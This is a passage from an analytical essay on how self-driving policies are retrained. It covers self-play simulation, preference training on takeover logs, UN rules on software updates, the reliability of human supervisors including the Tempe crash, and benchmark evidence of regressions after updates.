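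These choices limit one another. If the policy drifts half a metre to the right of the recorded line, the simulator has to show the parked van from a position no camera has occupied. If it turns into a side street, the simulator has to generate the whole scene from scratch. The policies that explore most freely therefore need the most generated images and rely on them most. Rendering takes a lot of computation for end-to-end systems, which take in raw sensor data, and any difference between the rendered and real images is a new source of distribution shift. Simulation avoids some of the danger of practising on the road, but what the policy learns there may not transfer to real driving.

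In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy without any human driving data. They used GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which copies of the same policy also control the surrounding traffic. The policy receives the road layout and the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers rather than images. They rewarded the policy for reaching its destination and penalized it for collisions and other bad driving. They varied these rewards between simulated drivers so that some would drive more aggressively than others.

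One computer with eight graphics processors simulates 42 years of driving, or about 368,000 hours, in one hour, while a car with a human supervisor provides one hour of practice in that time. After 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, a policy trained this way beat the previous best results on three benchmarks, including recorded scenes with human drivers. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

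This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to recover from mistakes and deal with other traffic without any demonstrations, because policies early in self-play training constantly drift into positions that recordings of good driving lack. The 17.5-year figure, however, comes from a simulation in which the policy always knows where everything is. A real car needs a perception system to supply that information, and if the system misses the ladder, the policy will pass the van as if the ladder weren't there. Copies of one policy may also settle on habits that people don't share, such as who goes first through a narrow gap. Testing against recorded human drivers only partly addresses this concern, because they can't respond freely to a car that wasn't there when they were recorded.

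In February 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's world model Genie 3, that generates matching camera and lidar data for events as unlikely as a tornado. The simulator could help most with scenes the fleet has never recorded, but those are also the scenes where Waymo has the least real data to check it against.

### Learning from recorded takeovers

Preference training uses two paths that a takeover log records from the same moment, the one the policy planned and the one the human then drove. Its best-known form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), was developed for language models. Unlike PVP and Hug-DRL, DPO needs no value network, and it trains on stored data with nobody in the car.

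DPO compares the policy in training with a frozen copy from before the training started. Let h be the new probability of the human's path divided by its old probability, and let p be the same ratio for the path the policy had planned. In the simplest setting, the loss for this pair is

loss = −ln( h / (h + p) )

Suppose the old policy gives a probability of 0.2 to steering left around the van, as the human did, and 0.6 to going straight on. Before training, h and p are both 1, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, then h = 0.4/0.2 = 2, p = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the loss falls to −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

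But the loss depends only on how the two paths compare. If the probabilities instead fall to 0.1 for steering left and 0.01 for going straight, then h = 0.5, p is about 0.017 and the loss is only 0.03. By this measure the policy has improved even more, although it is less likely to do what the human did. The remaining 89% of the probability has gone to paths that nobody compared, one of which may lead into oncoming traffic.

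This is a good reason to teach the human's action directly before training on preferences, as *TakeAD* (2025) does. The policy drives in a simulator, and an expert takes over when it gets into difficulty. The policy first learns to imitate the expert's recovery, as in DAgger, and then trains with DPO on the pair of paths. This repeats for several rounds. On Bench2Drive, *TakeAD* did better than methods that used imitation alone.

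*CoReVLA* (2025) applies DPO to a model that takes in images and text and produces driving actions. Its takeovers come from people in a virtual-reality room with the simulated road projected around them. On Bench2Drive it scored 72.18 out of 100 for driving, about 8 points above the previous best, and completed 50% of the routes, about 15 percentage points above the previous best. These are large gains, but the policy still failed on half of the routes. Because the people taking over are in no danger, they may also let the car go further wrong than they would on a street.

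Both methods inherit the supervisor's errors. If a nervous supervisor takes over when the car had planned a good path, DPO trains the policy away from that path.

Some developers doubt that corrections belong in a separate training stage. In a post quoted by Teslarati, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, compared supervised fine-tuning to "getting a haircut with a chainsaw". He argued for building it into the main training but gave no figures. The concern is reasonable, because late training on a few hundred takeovers can disturb skills that those takeovers don't exercise.

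### What the rules require when the software changes

In countries that use type approval, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. Software updates complicate this because they can change a car after it has been approved and sold. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, sets binding rules for these updates in the countries that apply it.

A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its update management system. For each update, it must then determine and record whether the change affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer must obtain an extension or a new approval before release. For updates sent over the air, it must also ensure the car can return to the previous version or reach a safe state if the installation fails.

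Regulation 156 makes no exception for learned software. It defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. A new version of our policy, retrained to pass parked vans, fits that definition. A car that adjusts its own network overnight receives no package, so the update procedure does not clearly cover it, but this gap is not an explicit ban on on-vehicle learning.

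In June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulation, adopted two newer rules on automated driving itself, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They contain largely the same requirements but fall under different treaties. Regulation 185 belongs to the type-approval system. A global technical regulation binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into domestic law, which suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

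Regulation 185 is not yet binding. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the UN working party responsible told AFP he expected the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

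The regulation does not require any particular kind of software. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities also audit the company's safety management, and the company must keep monitoring its vehicles after release. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a co-chair of the drafting group explaining at a March 2026 session that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits neural networks, because a short list of tests will not reveal their failures, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on the quality of the manufacturer's evidence. Virtual testing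 tools must therefore meet credibility criteria of their own, according to UN News.

The guidance that accompanies the two regulations explains their requirements "without introducing new obligations", according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The working party planned to have it adopted in March 2027. Much of what matters for learned systems is still on the drafters' list for a second phase. According to the summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, that list includes system updates and thresholds, "software parameter adaptation" and end-to-end AI, with draft proposals due by January 2029. Japan has asked the group to start by identifying the difficulties of end-to-end systems. It names limited insight into their decisions, results that are hard to reproduce, and difficulty finding the cause of an accident.

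Regulation 185 covers only Level 3 and above, so it excludes the customer-supervised Level 2 systems where most of the takeovers used for retraining occur. Those systems fall under separate rules such as UN Regulation No. 171. China has its own binding standard for Levels 3 and 4, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. In the United States, the road safety regulator NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft global regulation and on how it might affect domestic action. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving.

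### Does every retrained model need a new approval?

Regulators have argued about learning cars since at least 2021. During a discussion of Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), the suppliers' association CLEPA named continuous learning in an individual vehicle, as opposed to the fleet, as an issue for regulation. In the session report under UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the expert from the carmakers' association OICA agreed that new versions of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval need approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. An expert from the UN's telecommunication agency, the ITU, wanted such software frozen and tested first. At a later session, the ITU advised regulators to consider a general ban on online learning in vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At the same session,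 OICA pointed to "poisoned data", training examples that someone has corrupted.

UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, a guidance document that WP.29 adopted in June 2024, recommends that AI software updates not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. Like the statements above, it is not law.

A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs states more categorically that learning in regulated automotive safety systems does not happen as incremental training in the field, and that retraining produces a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment and a controlled release under Regulation 156. This describes the fixed-release model well, but the summary gives neither the document's author nor its status, so it would be a mistake to cite the statement as a WP.29 decision.

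In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a different way to control learned software. Authorities would audit a manufacturer's "AI management system", which covers how the company handles data, develops and validates models, controls changes and monitors vehicles in use. This system would be added to the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the advantages include avoiding AI tests for each product and re-approval of model updates. The proposal is a presentation to a working group and has no legal force.

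The best argument for auditing a company's release process instead of approving each version is speed. Waymo began installing its fix nine days after the Phoenix collisions. If approval had taken two months, its cars would have kept a known fault for most of the winter or stayed off the road. A company that retrains monthly would need a dozen approvals a year, and the authority might learn little from each, because a policy can pass a familiar list of tests and still fail on the street. An auditor may learn more by examining how the company looks for regressions than by watching a car repeat a standard test.

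An audit examines the process and not the driving policy it produces, so a company can follow every step and still release a version that fails beside one kind of van. Re-approval at least gives someone outside the company a reason to examine that version. Without it, the manufacturer would largely decide whether a new model is safe enough, while also bearing the cost of any delay.

The 2024 guidance and the Dutch proposal conflict only where an update changes a certified function significantly, and neither settles how to recognise such a change in a neural network. Comparing behaviour would be a better test than counting altered parameters, because retraining may shift all of them slightly and leave the driving almost the same, while a small shift in a few may make the car ignore cyclists. An authority could require the old and new versions to drive through the same 100,000 simulated situations,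 including some that the manufacturer has never seen, and examine those in which they act differently. If there are 300, experts can look at every one. An update with only a small number of harmless differences could be released on the basis of the audit, and any other update would need a new approval. This comparison would still miss regressions in situations outside the collection.

Comparing a new driving policy with the one it would replace requires both to stay fixed during testing. A manufacturer that retrains centrally has two fixed versions to compare for every release. A car that retrains itself would have to keep driving with its old policy until the new one had been tested elsewhere and approved, which would amount to receiving a fixed release.

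## Can a human supervisor be relied on as safeguard and teacher?

A developer that retrains centrally still depends on the people in its cars to catch the current version's mistakes until the next one arrives, and it uses recordings of their takeovers for the retraining. As a safeguard, a supervisor only has to prevent a crash, so a clumsy swerve that misses a parked van is a success. To serve as a teacher, the supervisor also has to act at the right moment, for a good reason and in a way worth copying.

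### Why better automation is harder to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote *Ironies of Automation* (1983) when automation was mostly found in chemical plants and on flight decks. She argued that designers remove the human operator because they consider people unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, including stepping in when the automation fails.

Bainbridge's best-known point, for which she cites earlier experiments on vigilance, is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators who stop controlling a process by hand also lose their timing and their feel for how strongly to act, so a former expert may overcorrect like a beginner. A takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so it calls for more skill than normal operation does. Operators also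 need to know what the process has been doing. In manually run plants, they sometimes came in a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone may have one second to do so.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the most investment in training the human. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* finds that technology has become faster and more reliable since she wrote, but that the ironies she described remain.

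The half-hour limit probably doesn't transfer directly to cars, because the view through a windscreen changes constantly. Some researchers doubt the effect altogether. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review, argues against Hancock's view that the decline in attention is mostly a product of laboratory tasks, citing studies of automated driving in which people became worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. These studies support Bainbridge's claim that attention declines over time, but they are weaker support for her half-hour figure.

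### How long a takeover takes

At 50 km/h, the car travels about 21 metres before a supervisor who needs 1.5 seconds to react starts braking. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², takes another 14 metres. To stop behind the van, the supervisor has to notice the problem at least 35 metres away.

Many people need longer than 1.5 seconds to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover experiments, found that the average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 38 metres. People generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been doing something else, especially if it took thought.

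These times are measured from a takeover request to the start of manual driving. A Level 2 car often makes no request, so the supervisor must first notice the danger unaided. A supervisor who has been watching closely may see it coming and need very little time. The mean is therefore a poor estimate of how long either an attentive or an inattentive supervisor will need.

The largest dataset of takeovers on real roads reviewed here comes from Wang and Zhou (2026), *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, who used either factory-fitted assistance or openpilot, an add-on driving system. Most of their analysis uses 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was only staying in lane or following another vehicle.

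In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

The 78.5% would include drivers who took over early but braked gently at first, so it does not show that 78.5% of these drivers reacted late. Time to collision keeps falling until the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. For a car closing at 10 m/s on another 40 metres ahead, that threshold is 100/40 = 2.5 m/s².

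A separate set of 749 events that Wang and Zhou selected as safety-critical provides better evidence of late takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. Time to collision dropped below two seconds in 40% of these, and 17% of the drivers braked harder than 5 m/s². Because the researchers picked events that looked dangerous, these shares don't apply to takeovers in general. The dataset contains only takeovers that happened, so it cannot show how often a driver missed an error.

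### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

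- 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone.
- At 5.6 seconds, the system detected the pedestrian. It kept changing its mind between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly.
- At 1.2 seconds, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator act.
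- At about 1 second, the operator looked up.
- At 0.2 seconds, the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.
- At 0.02 seconds, the operator began to steer. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

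The operator's phone account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds on the street where the crash later happened. She was already looking down before the car left Uber's premises, so tiredness from watching doesn't explain this. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. A plausible explanation is that those trips taught her it was safe to look away, though one case can't prove this.

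Uber had also removed other protections. The car's maker, Volvo, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off while its own system was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

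The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors. Uber relied on the operator alone to respond in an emergency that called for hard braking, but it had little idea whether she was paying attention.

### Can training, monitoring or alarms fix this?

Professional test drivers may be more reliable than customers, and training can teach them how to take over, but their employer still has to make sure they watch the road. The Tempe operator had completed three weeks of training, part of which normally took place on a closed course with moving pedestrian dummies. Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. In the eleven months to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule, even though it checked infrequently and usually only after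 someone reported a problem.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera that alerts the operator and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Such a camera could have alerted the operator repeatedly in Tempe, where the operator looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the final three minutes before the crash. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the camera began to address the failures in oversight, but it reported no measurement of their effect.

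A driver can also look at the van without paying attention to it. Plants used to make operators log readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A camera can still rule out the worst behaviour, such as watching television, and that alone would be very useful.

Tesla's version 15 relaxes attention monitoring in the faster driving profiles, but it also makes monitoring work more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, according to release notes reprinted by Teslarati. The notes list both changes as improvements. Relaxing the monitoring is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a faster car covers more road during each second of inattention, and the notes include no evidence that drivers in those profiles need less checking.

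Customers also vary more than employees do. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla video of a 93-year-old woman using the system to visit her family, although Tesla's instructions require an attentive driver. Injury lawyers quoted in the article argue that people with slow reactions or failing eyesight make poor backups. The lawyers have an interest in saying so, and an older person might still be safer with the system than driving alone, but the article has no data on that comparison. It also reports that NHTSA is investigating Teslas that ran red lights and will examine whether their drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

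A car could also request help when it needs it, so that nobody has to watch continuously. In the real-vehicle tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars about to drift out of their lane issued takeover requests an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving it. The paper gives an average reaction time of 2.72 seconds, so a driver who relied on these requests would usually respond after the car had left its lane. Methods such as ThriftyDAgger and SAGE are designed to request help earlier, but a system can do so only for dangers it has recognised, and Uber's system recognised the danger too late.

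A person who has stopped following events may respond badly even to a timely alarm. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* notes that such operators can have trouble working out why the automation failed and what to do about it.

For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response, and says that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. In a car, the obvious candidate is emergency braking that works independently of the driving policy. Volvo's simulation suggests that such braking would have helped more in the Tempe crash than a faster alarm.

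### What a takeover teaches

Many takeovers are not corrections. Wang and Zhou kept only 38% of their clips after removing planned turns and lane changes, unclear cases, and stops that the assistance couldn't handle, such as those at red lights. The share would probably differ for a more capable system, since people wouldn't have to take over for every turn. But if a driver turns off to buy petrol and the developer treats this as a correction, the policy learns that going straight on was wrong.

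A late takeover prevents the crash but teaches the wrong timing. Wang and Zhou provide a way to estimate what an earlier correction might have looked like. From 822 cases they fitted a formula for how hard drivers brake after taking over:

braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × (c/s)

Here v is the car's speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and c the closing speed, in metres and seconds. At 15 m/s, with a gap of 30 metres closing at 5 m/s, the formula gives about 1.9 m/s². If the driver waits until the gap is 15 metres, the formula gives about 4.4 m/s². The log of a late takeover contains only the harder braking, so a policy that copies it will learn to brake late and hard. A developer could use the formula to add the gentler response at 30 metres.

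Wang and Zhou used the formula to compare assisted driving with what a typical human would have done over the previous second, rather than to train a policy. They found that takeovers were more likely when the car was closing faster than the formula predicted. Adding this comparison to a model that already included measures such as closing speed improved its predictions only slightly. Given a moment just before a takeover and one without a takeover, the model ranked them correctly 76.5% of the time instead of 75.6%. Something other than these measures of danger evidently influences when people take over, and taste may be part of it.

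Some takeovers also contain poor driving. In an earlier incident in the NTSB report, an Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. That may well have been the lesser harm, so the operator may have done well as a safeguard, but a system trained to imitate the takeover would be learning from a collision.

Even a careful supervisor can be wrong about which action was better. Bainbridge asks how a person can tell which of a computer's decisions to accept if the computer is making them because it can do so better than the person. For example, a supervisor who dislikes a 60-centimetre gap beside the van may override the car, although moving further out would bring it closer to oncoming traffic.

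It is less clear how much such faults harm the trained policy. The simulator study by Wu and colleagues compared people with and without half an hour's practice, rather than prompt and late takeovers. Huang and colleagues suspected that badly timed takeovers had contributed to two of their failed training runs, but did not test this. A direct test would be to train the same policy several times on the same takeovers, shifting their timing by half a second or a second, or adding needless ones.

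### Asking drivers why they took over

Asking the driver is a simple way to separate useful takeovers from the rest. Uber's test cars showed two icons for ten seconds after an operator took over, "Critical" for a potential hazard and "Autonomy" for odd but harmless behaviour. Uber told operators to press one of the two if they could, and to report the takeover to their supervisor after pulling over or finishing the route.

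In version 14 of its supervised system, Tesla asked drivers to classify each takeover as Parking, Navigation, Critical or Other, using a menu that stayed on the screen until they picked one. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners found the menu so irritating that they pressed "Critical" every time. This is anecdotal evidence from a trade website, but the effect could be large even if only a minority did it. If 5 out of 100 takeovers are really critical, and drivers press "Critical" for those and for 20 of the others just to clear the screen, only 5 of the 25 "Critical" labels are correct.

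Tesla dropped the menu in version 15, in November 2026, for reasons that are unclear. Teslarati's writer thinks Tesla's software will work out by itself why drivers take over. That seems feasible for parking and navigation, because the car's location and route mostly show the reason. It will be harder to tell a driver who saw a child behind the van from one who dislikes narrow gaps, since the recording may look the same in both cases.

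Developers can also give takeovers extra weight in training, on the theory that they contain more information than uneventful driving. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compares such a method with HG-DAgger in the MetaDrive simulator. The weighted method completed 61% of test drives, while HG-DAgger completed 4%. But the weighted method also had more collisions and lane departures per drive (3.61 against 2.63), perhaps because its cars got further. The two methods differ in more than the weighting, and HG-DAgger's 4% matches the figure in Huang and colleagues' earlier study, so it may not be an independent result.

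Giving takeovers more weight in training also gives more weight to the supervisor's mistakes. If takeovers make up 10% of the training data and a fifth of them are needless, needless takeovers make up 2% of it. If the developer raises the share of takeovers to half, needless takeovers make up 10%.

Wasif and colleagues partly avoid this in their own system, RAIL, which also gives more weight to moments when sensors indicate danger, such as a short time to collision, whether or not anyone took over. RAIL completed 85% of test drives, the same as HAIM-DRL, but none of the tests isolates the effect of the weighting. RAIL also chooses between several protective responses, such as braking or limiting the steering, and counts a choice as successful if no takeover follows within a set time. A poor choice can therefore count as a success if the supervisor has stopped watching.

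### Fewer errors, fewer lessons

As the driving improves, the supervisor becomes less useful in both roles. Suppose a customer drives 15,000 km a year and the car makes a dangerous error every 100 km, or 150 a year. With so much going wrong the customer stays alert and catches 99% of them, which leaves 1.5 missed errors a year. A new version makes 25 times fewer errors, only six a year. If the customer relaxes and now catches 80%, 1.2 are missed. The system is 25 times better, but the number of errors that get past both the car and the human has fallen by only a fifth. (The catch rates are invented, and most missed errors would not cause a crash.)

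Meanwhile, the number of takeovers each car can learn from falls from about 148 a year to about 5. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would still produce nearly half a million takeovers a year, so developers who retrain centrally needn't run out of examples. But they can't pool supervisors' attention in the same way, because each car still depends on the one person sitting in it.

Missed errors also affect the training data. If a method treats the absence of a takeover as approval, the share of dangerous errors labeled acceptable rises from 1% to 20% in this example. Developers could reduce this mislabeling by counting the absence of a takeover as approval only when a camera shows that the driver was looking at the road.

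Bainbridge considered making failures more frequent to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the system. She also suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, as one way to keep up their manual skills. This would be easy to arrange for test drivers and might also give the learning system some ordinary human driving to train on, but it wouldn't make the drivers watch more closely during the rest of the shift.

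### Measuring the protection

To measure how much protection a supervisor adds, we can compare the crashes that happen under supervision with those the same system would have had on the same roads with nobody able to intervene. Suppose the system alone would have crashed 100 times, and supervisors prevent 90 of these crashes but cause 5 others by taking over badly. That leaves 15 crashes, so supervision reduces crashes by 85%. Counting takeovers doesn't measure this protection, because a low count can mean either good driving or an inattentive human.

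Developers could estimate how many crashes the takeovers prevented by running a simulation from the moment of each takeover, with the policy still driving and other traffic reacting to it. The estimate would be only as accurate as the simulation, and it wouldn't show which drivers had been paying attention.

A staged test would measure attention more directly. After an hour or two of faultless driving on a closed road, the car would steer towards a foam van, and researchers would record whether the supervisor took over in time. Each person could take part only once, because the surprise would make them more alert afterwards. If the true share of supervisors who take over in time is around 90%, testing about 400 people would be enough to measure it to within three percentage points. The test would probably overestimate this share, since people tend to behave better when they know they are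 in an experiment.

A company with a large fleet could also randomly assign its drivers to strict or relaxed attention monitoring and compare near-misses. Tesla could have done this before relaxing the rules in version 15. It would be more ethical than removing the supervisor at random, though it would measure the value of stricter monitoring, not the value of having a supervisor.

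## Do updates make the driving safer, and how could anyone tell?

Takeovers, fleet recordings and simulated practice all provide training data for the next version of a driving policy, but that version won't necessarily drive better than the current one. Hu and colleagues point out that more data can even introduce regressions, which developers can miss if they look only at average scores.

### Why a network forgets

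A neural network uses the same parameters for everything it has learned. Training on new examples changes the parameters to reduce the error on those examples, and nothing in the calculation protects older skills. Researchers call a severe loss of these skills catastrophic forgetting.

A toy driving policy has two parameters, a and b. It adds a if a stationary vehicle is in the way, and b if that vehicle is parked at the kerb. A total of 1 means pull out and pass, and 0 means wait behind. With a = 1 and b = 0, the policy passes a van parked at the kerb, but it also tries to pass cars waiting at a red light. The developer trains it on examples of cars waiting at red lights. These examples don't involve b, so training lowers a to 0. The policy now waits behind those cars, but it also waits behind the parked van.

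The policy could have learned both skills, because a = 0 and b = 1 gives the right answer each time. Training would have reached these values if the developer had used replay, which here means mixing in some van examples. Another method, gradient projection, allows only changes that keep the answers to old examples the same. Here, b would have to rise by as much as a falls, which also leads to a = 0 and b = 1.

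A network's average score can rise after an update even if the network now fails some situations it used to pass. Suppose the old version passes 900 of 1,000 test situations. The new version fails 40 of those 900 but passes 50 that the old one failed, so its total rises to 910. A customer whose route to work includes one of the 40 now has a car that handles that situation worse, and the customer has not been warned.

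### Twenty-four series of updates

*Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) updated two driving policies, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, step by step and compared the results with the starting version, which the paper calls the deployed version. Its benchmark, ContinualDrive, is the most direct test of updates covered here. Both policies receive the positions of nearby road users instead of camera images. The data came from nuPlan, a collection of real recorded drives with its own simulator.

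Li, Mao and colleagues sorted the recordings into seven groups, with names such as "follow-lead" and "stationary", and trained each policy on one group after another. (The names are rough labels. In five of the groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples carry the type the group is named after.) They compared four ways of updating:

- changing all the parameters
- adding small trainable networks called adapters and leaving the original parameters frozen
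- using adapters with replay of up to 512 stored examples from each earlier group
- using adapters with gradient projection

They ran each combination of policy and method three times, twice in the same order with different random seeds and once in reverse order, for a total of 24 runs.

The main test used 56 closed-loop scenarios of 20 seconds each, eight from each group. A policy passes a scenario if it causes no collision, stays within the drivable area, keeps to the correct direction of travel and makes a minimum amount of progress. It also gets an overall driving score between 0 and 1. The open-loop error is the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. The table shows results from the first run in the main order.

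| Policy and update method | Closed-loop score | Passes lost / gained | Open-loop error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, deployed version | 0.528 | – | 3.56 |
| All parameters | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 5.49 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 4.84 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 3.03 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 4.21 |
| Diffusion Planner, deployed version | 0.823 | – | 2.98 |
| All parameters | 0.538 | 14 / 3 | 8.37 |
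| Adapters | 0.318 | 28 / 2 | 11.17 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 1 / 2 | 3.84 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | 1 / 3 | 3.91 |

None of the 24 runs produced a final version that was measurably better than the deployed one in closed loop. Li, Mao and colleagues calculated 96 confidence intervals for the change in driving score and pass rate, with other traffic either replaying its recorded movements or reacting, and none lay entirely above zero. PlanTF passed only 32 of the 56 scenarios at the start, so it had plenty of room to improve, but its score fell in all 12 of its runs.

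With only 56 scenarios, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner, so it would probably have missed a real gain of 0.05. Li, Mao and colleagues therefore tested the eight final versions in the table on 630 scenarios. All eight scored below the deployed version. Diffusion Planner with replay, which had not seemed to get worse in the smaller test, scored 0.820 against 0.851. They give no confidence intervals for the larger test, but it shows no sign of an improvement that the smaller one missed.

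### Closer to the human path, worse at driving

PlanTF's open-loop error improved in 6 of its 12 runs, but its closed-loop score fell in all of them. A developer who released every version with a lower open-loop error would have released six that drove worse than the one they replaced.

An average distance can improve in this way because it weights every metre equally. Suppose an update moves the planned path half a metre closer to the human's in nine scenes on open roads, but two metres further away in a tenth scene, beside the van. The car now hits the van, but the average error still falls by a quarter of a metre.

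Open-loop error was still useful for detecting collapses in driving. It rose sharply in all four runs in which Diffusion Planner's driving collapsed, and calculating it takes far less work than running a simulation. Li, Mao and colleagues recommend using it for this purpose and using closed-loop tests to judge whether an update is good enough.

### Damage that a final score can miss

Most of Diffusion Planner's collapse with plain adapters came from training on a single group, "stationary". This raised the average path error on the other six groups by 8 to 10 metres, whether "stationary" came first, fourth or last. When another group followed, training on that group largely undid the damage. The final score was 0.318 when "stationary" came last and 0.776 when the order was reversed.

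If every update had been a release, customers would have driven the damaged version until the next one arrived, and a test of the final version would have shown little sign of it. (The collapse may partly reflect the training recipe. The published Diffusion Planner averages its parameters over many training steps, and Li, Mao and colleagues left this averaging out.)

Research on forgetting usually compares the final score on each group of scenarios with the score just after training on that group. By this measure PlanTF showed almost no forgetting, with an average change of −0.007. But the measure misses any damage done before a group's own training ends, and just after training on a group, PlanTF already scored 0.130 lower on that group's scenarios than the deployed version had. In the first run in the main order, the first update alone caused between 44% and 93% of this loss, depending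 on the update method. When that update changed all parameters, it cut the average score over the seven groups by 0.217, so it also harmed driving in groups not yet used for training.

The average change was only −0.007, but many individual results changed. Across the 12 runs, Li, Mao and colleagues made 576 comparisons between a scenario's result just after training on its group and its result at the end. PlanTF went from pass to fail in 116 of them and from fail to pass in 117. Some of this is chance, because two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on between 4 and 13 of the 56 scenarios. A developer should measure this random variation before attributing every lost pass to an update.

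### How far the results reach

ContinualDrive tests offline updates on recordings of expert driving. It involves no takeovers, reinforcement learning or on-vehicle learning, and its sequence of updates comes from re-sorted recordings, not from a fleet's experience over time. The updates were a form of behaviour cloning, so they offered few examples of the policy's own mistakes. This may help explain why training PlanTF on a group did not bring its score on that group back up to the deployed version's. Corrections or practice in simulation might have worked better, but the study didn't test them.

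The policies are also small, with 2 million and 6 million parameters, and the researchers trained PlanTF's "deployed" version themselves. They used a fixed training recipe and always kept the last version, whereas a company would adjust the recipe and discard bad versions. But choosing better versions would not have helped much here, since even the biggest gain in score at any stage of the main runs, picked in hindsight, was 0.032, with a confidence interval from −0.079 to 0.144.

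I expect the order problem to be worse for on-vehicle learning. A developer can shuffle recordings from a whole fleet, but a single car encounters situations in the order its owner happens to drive through them, perhaps two weeks of motorways on holiday and then narrow streets again. This resembles training on one group at a time.

 

### Mixing in old examples

Replay needs little storage. In ContinualDrive, it used at most 3,072 stored examples, less than 1% of the training data. When Diffusion Planner trained on the "stationary" group last, replay removed almost 99% of the increase in path error that this update caused on the other groups.

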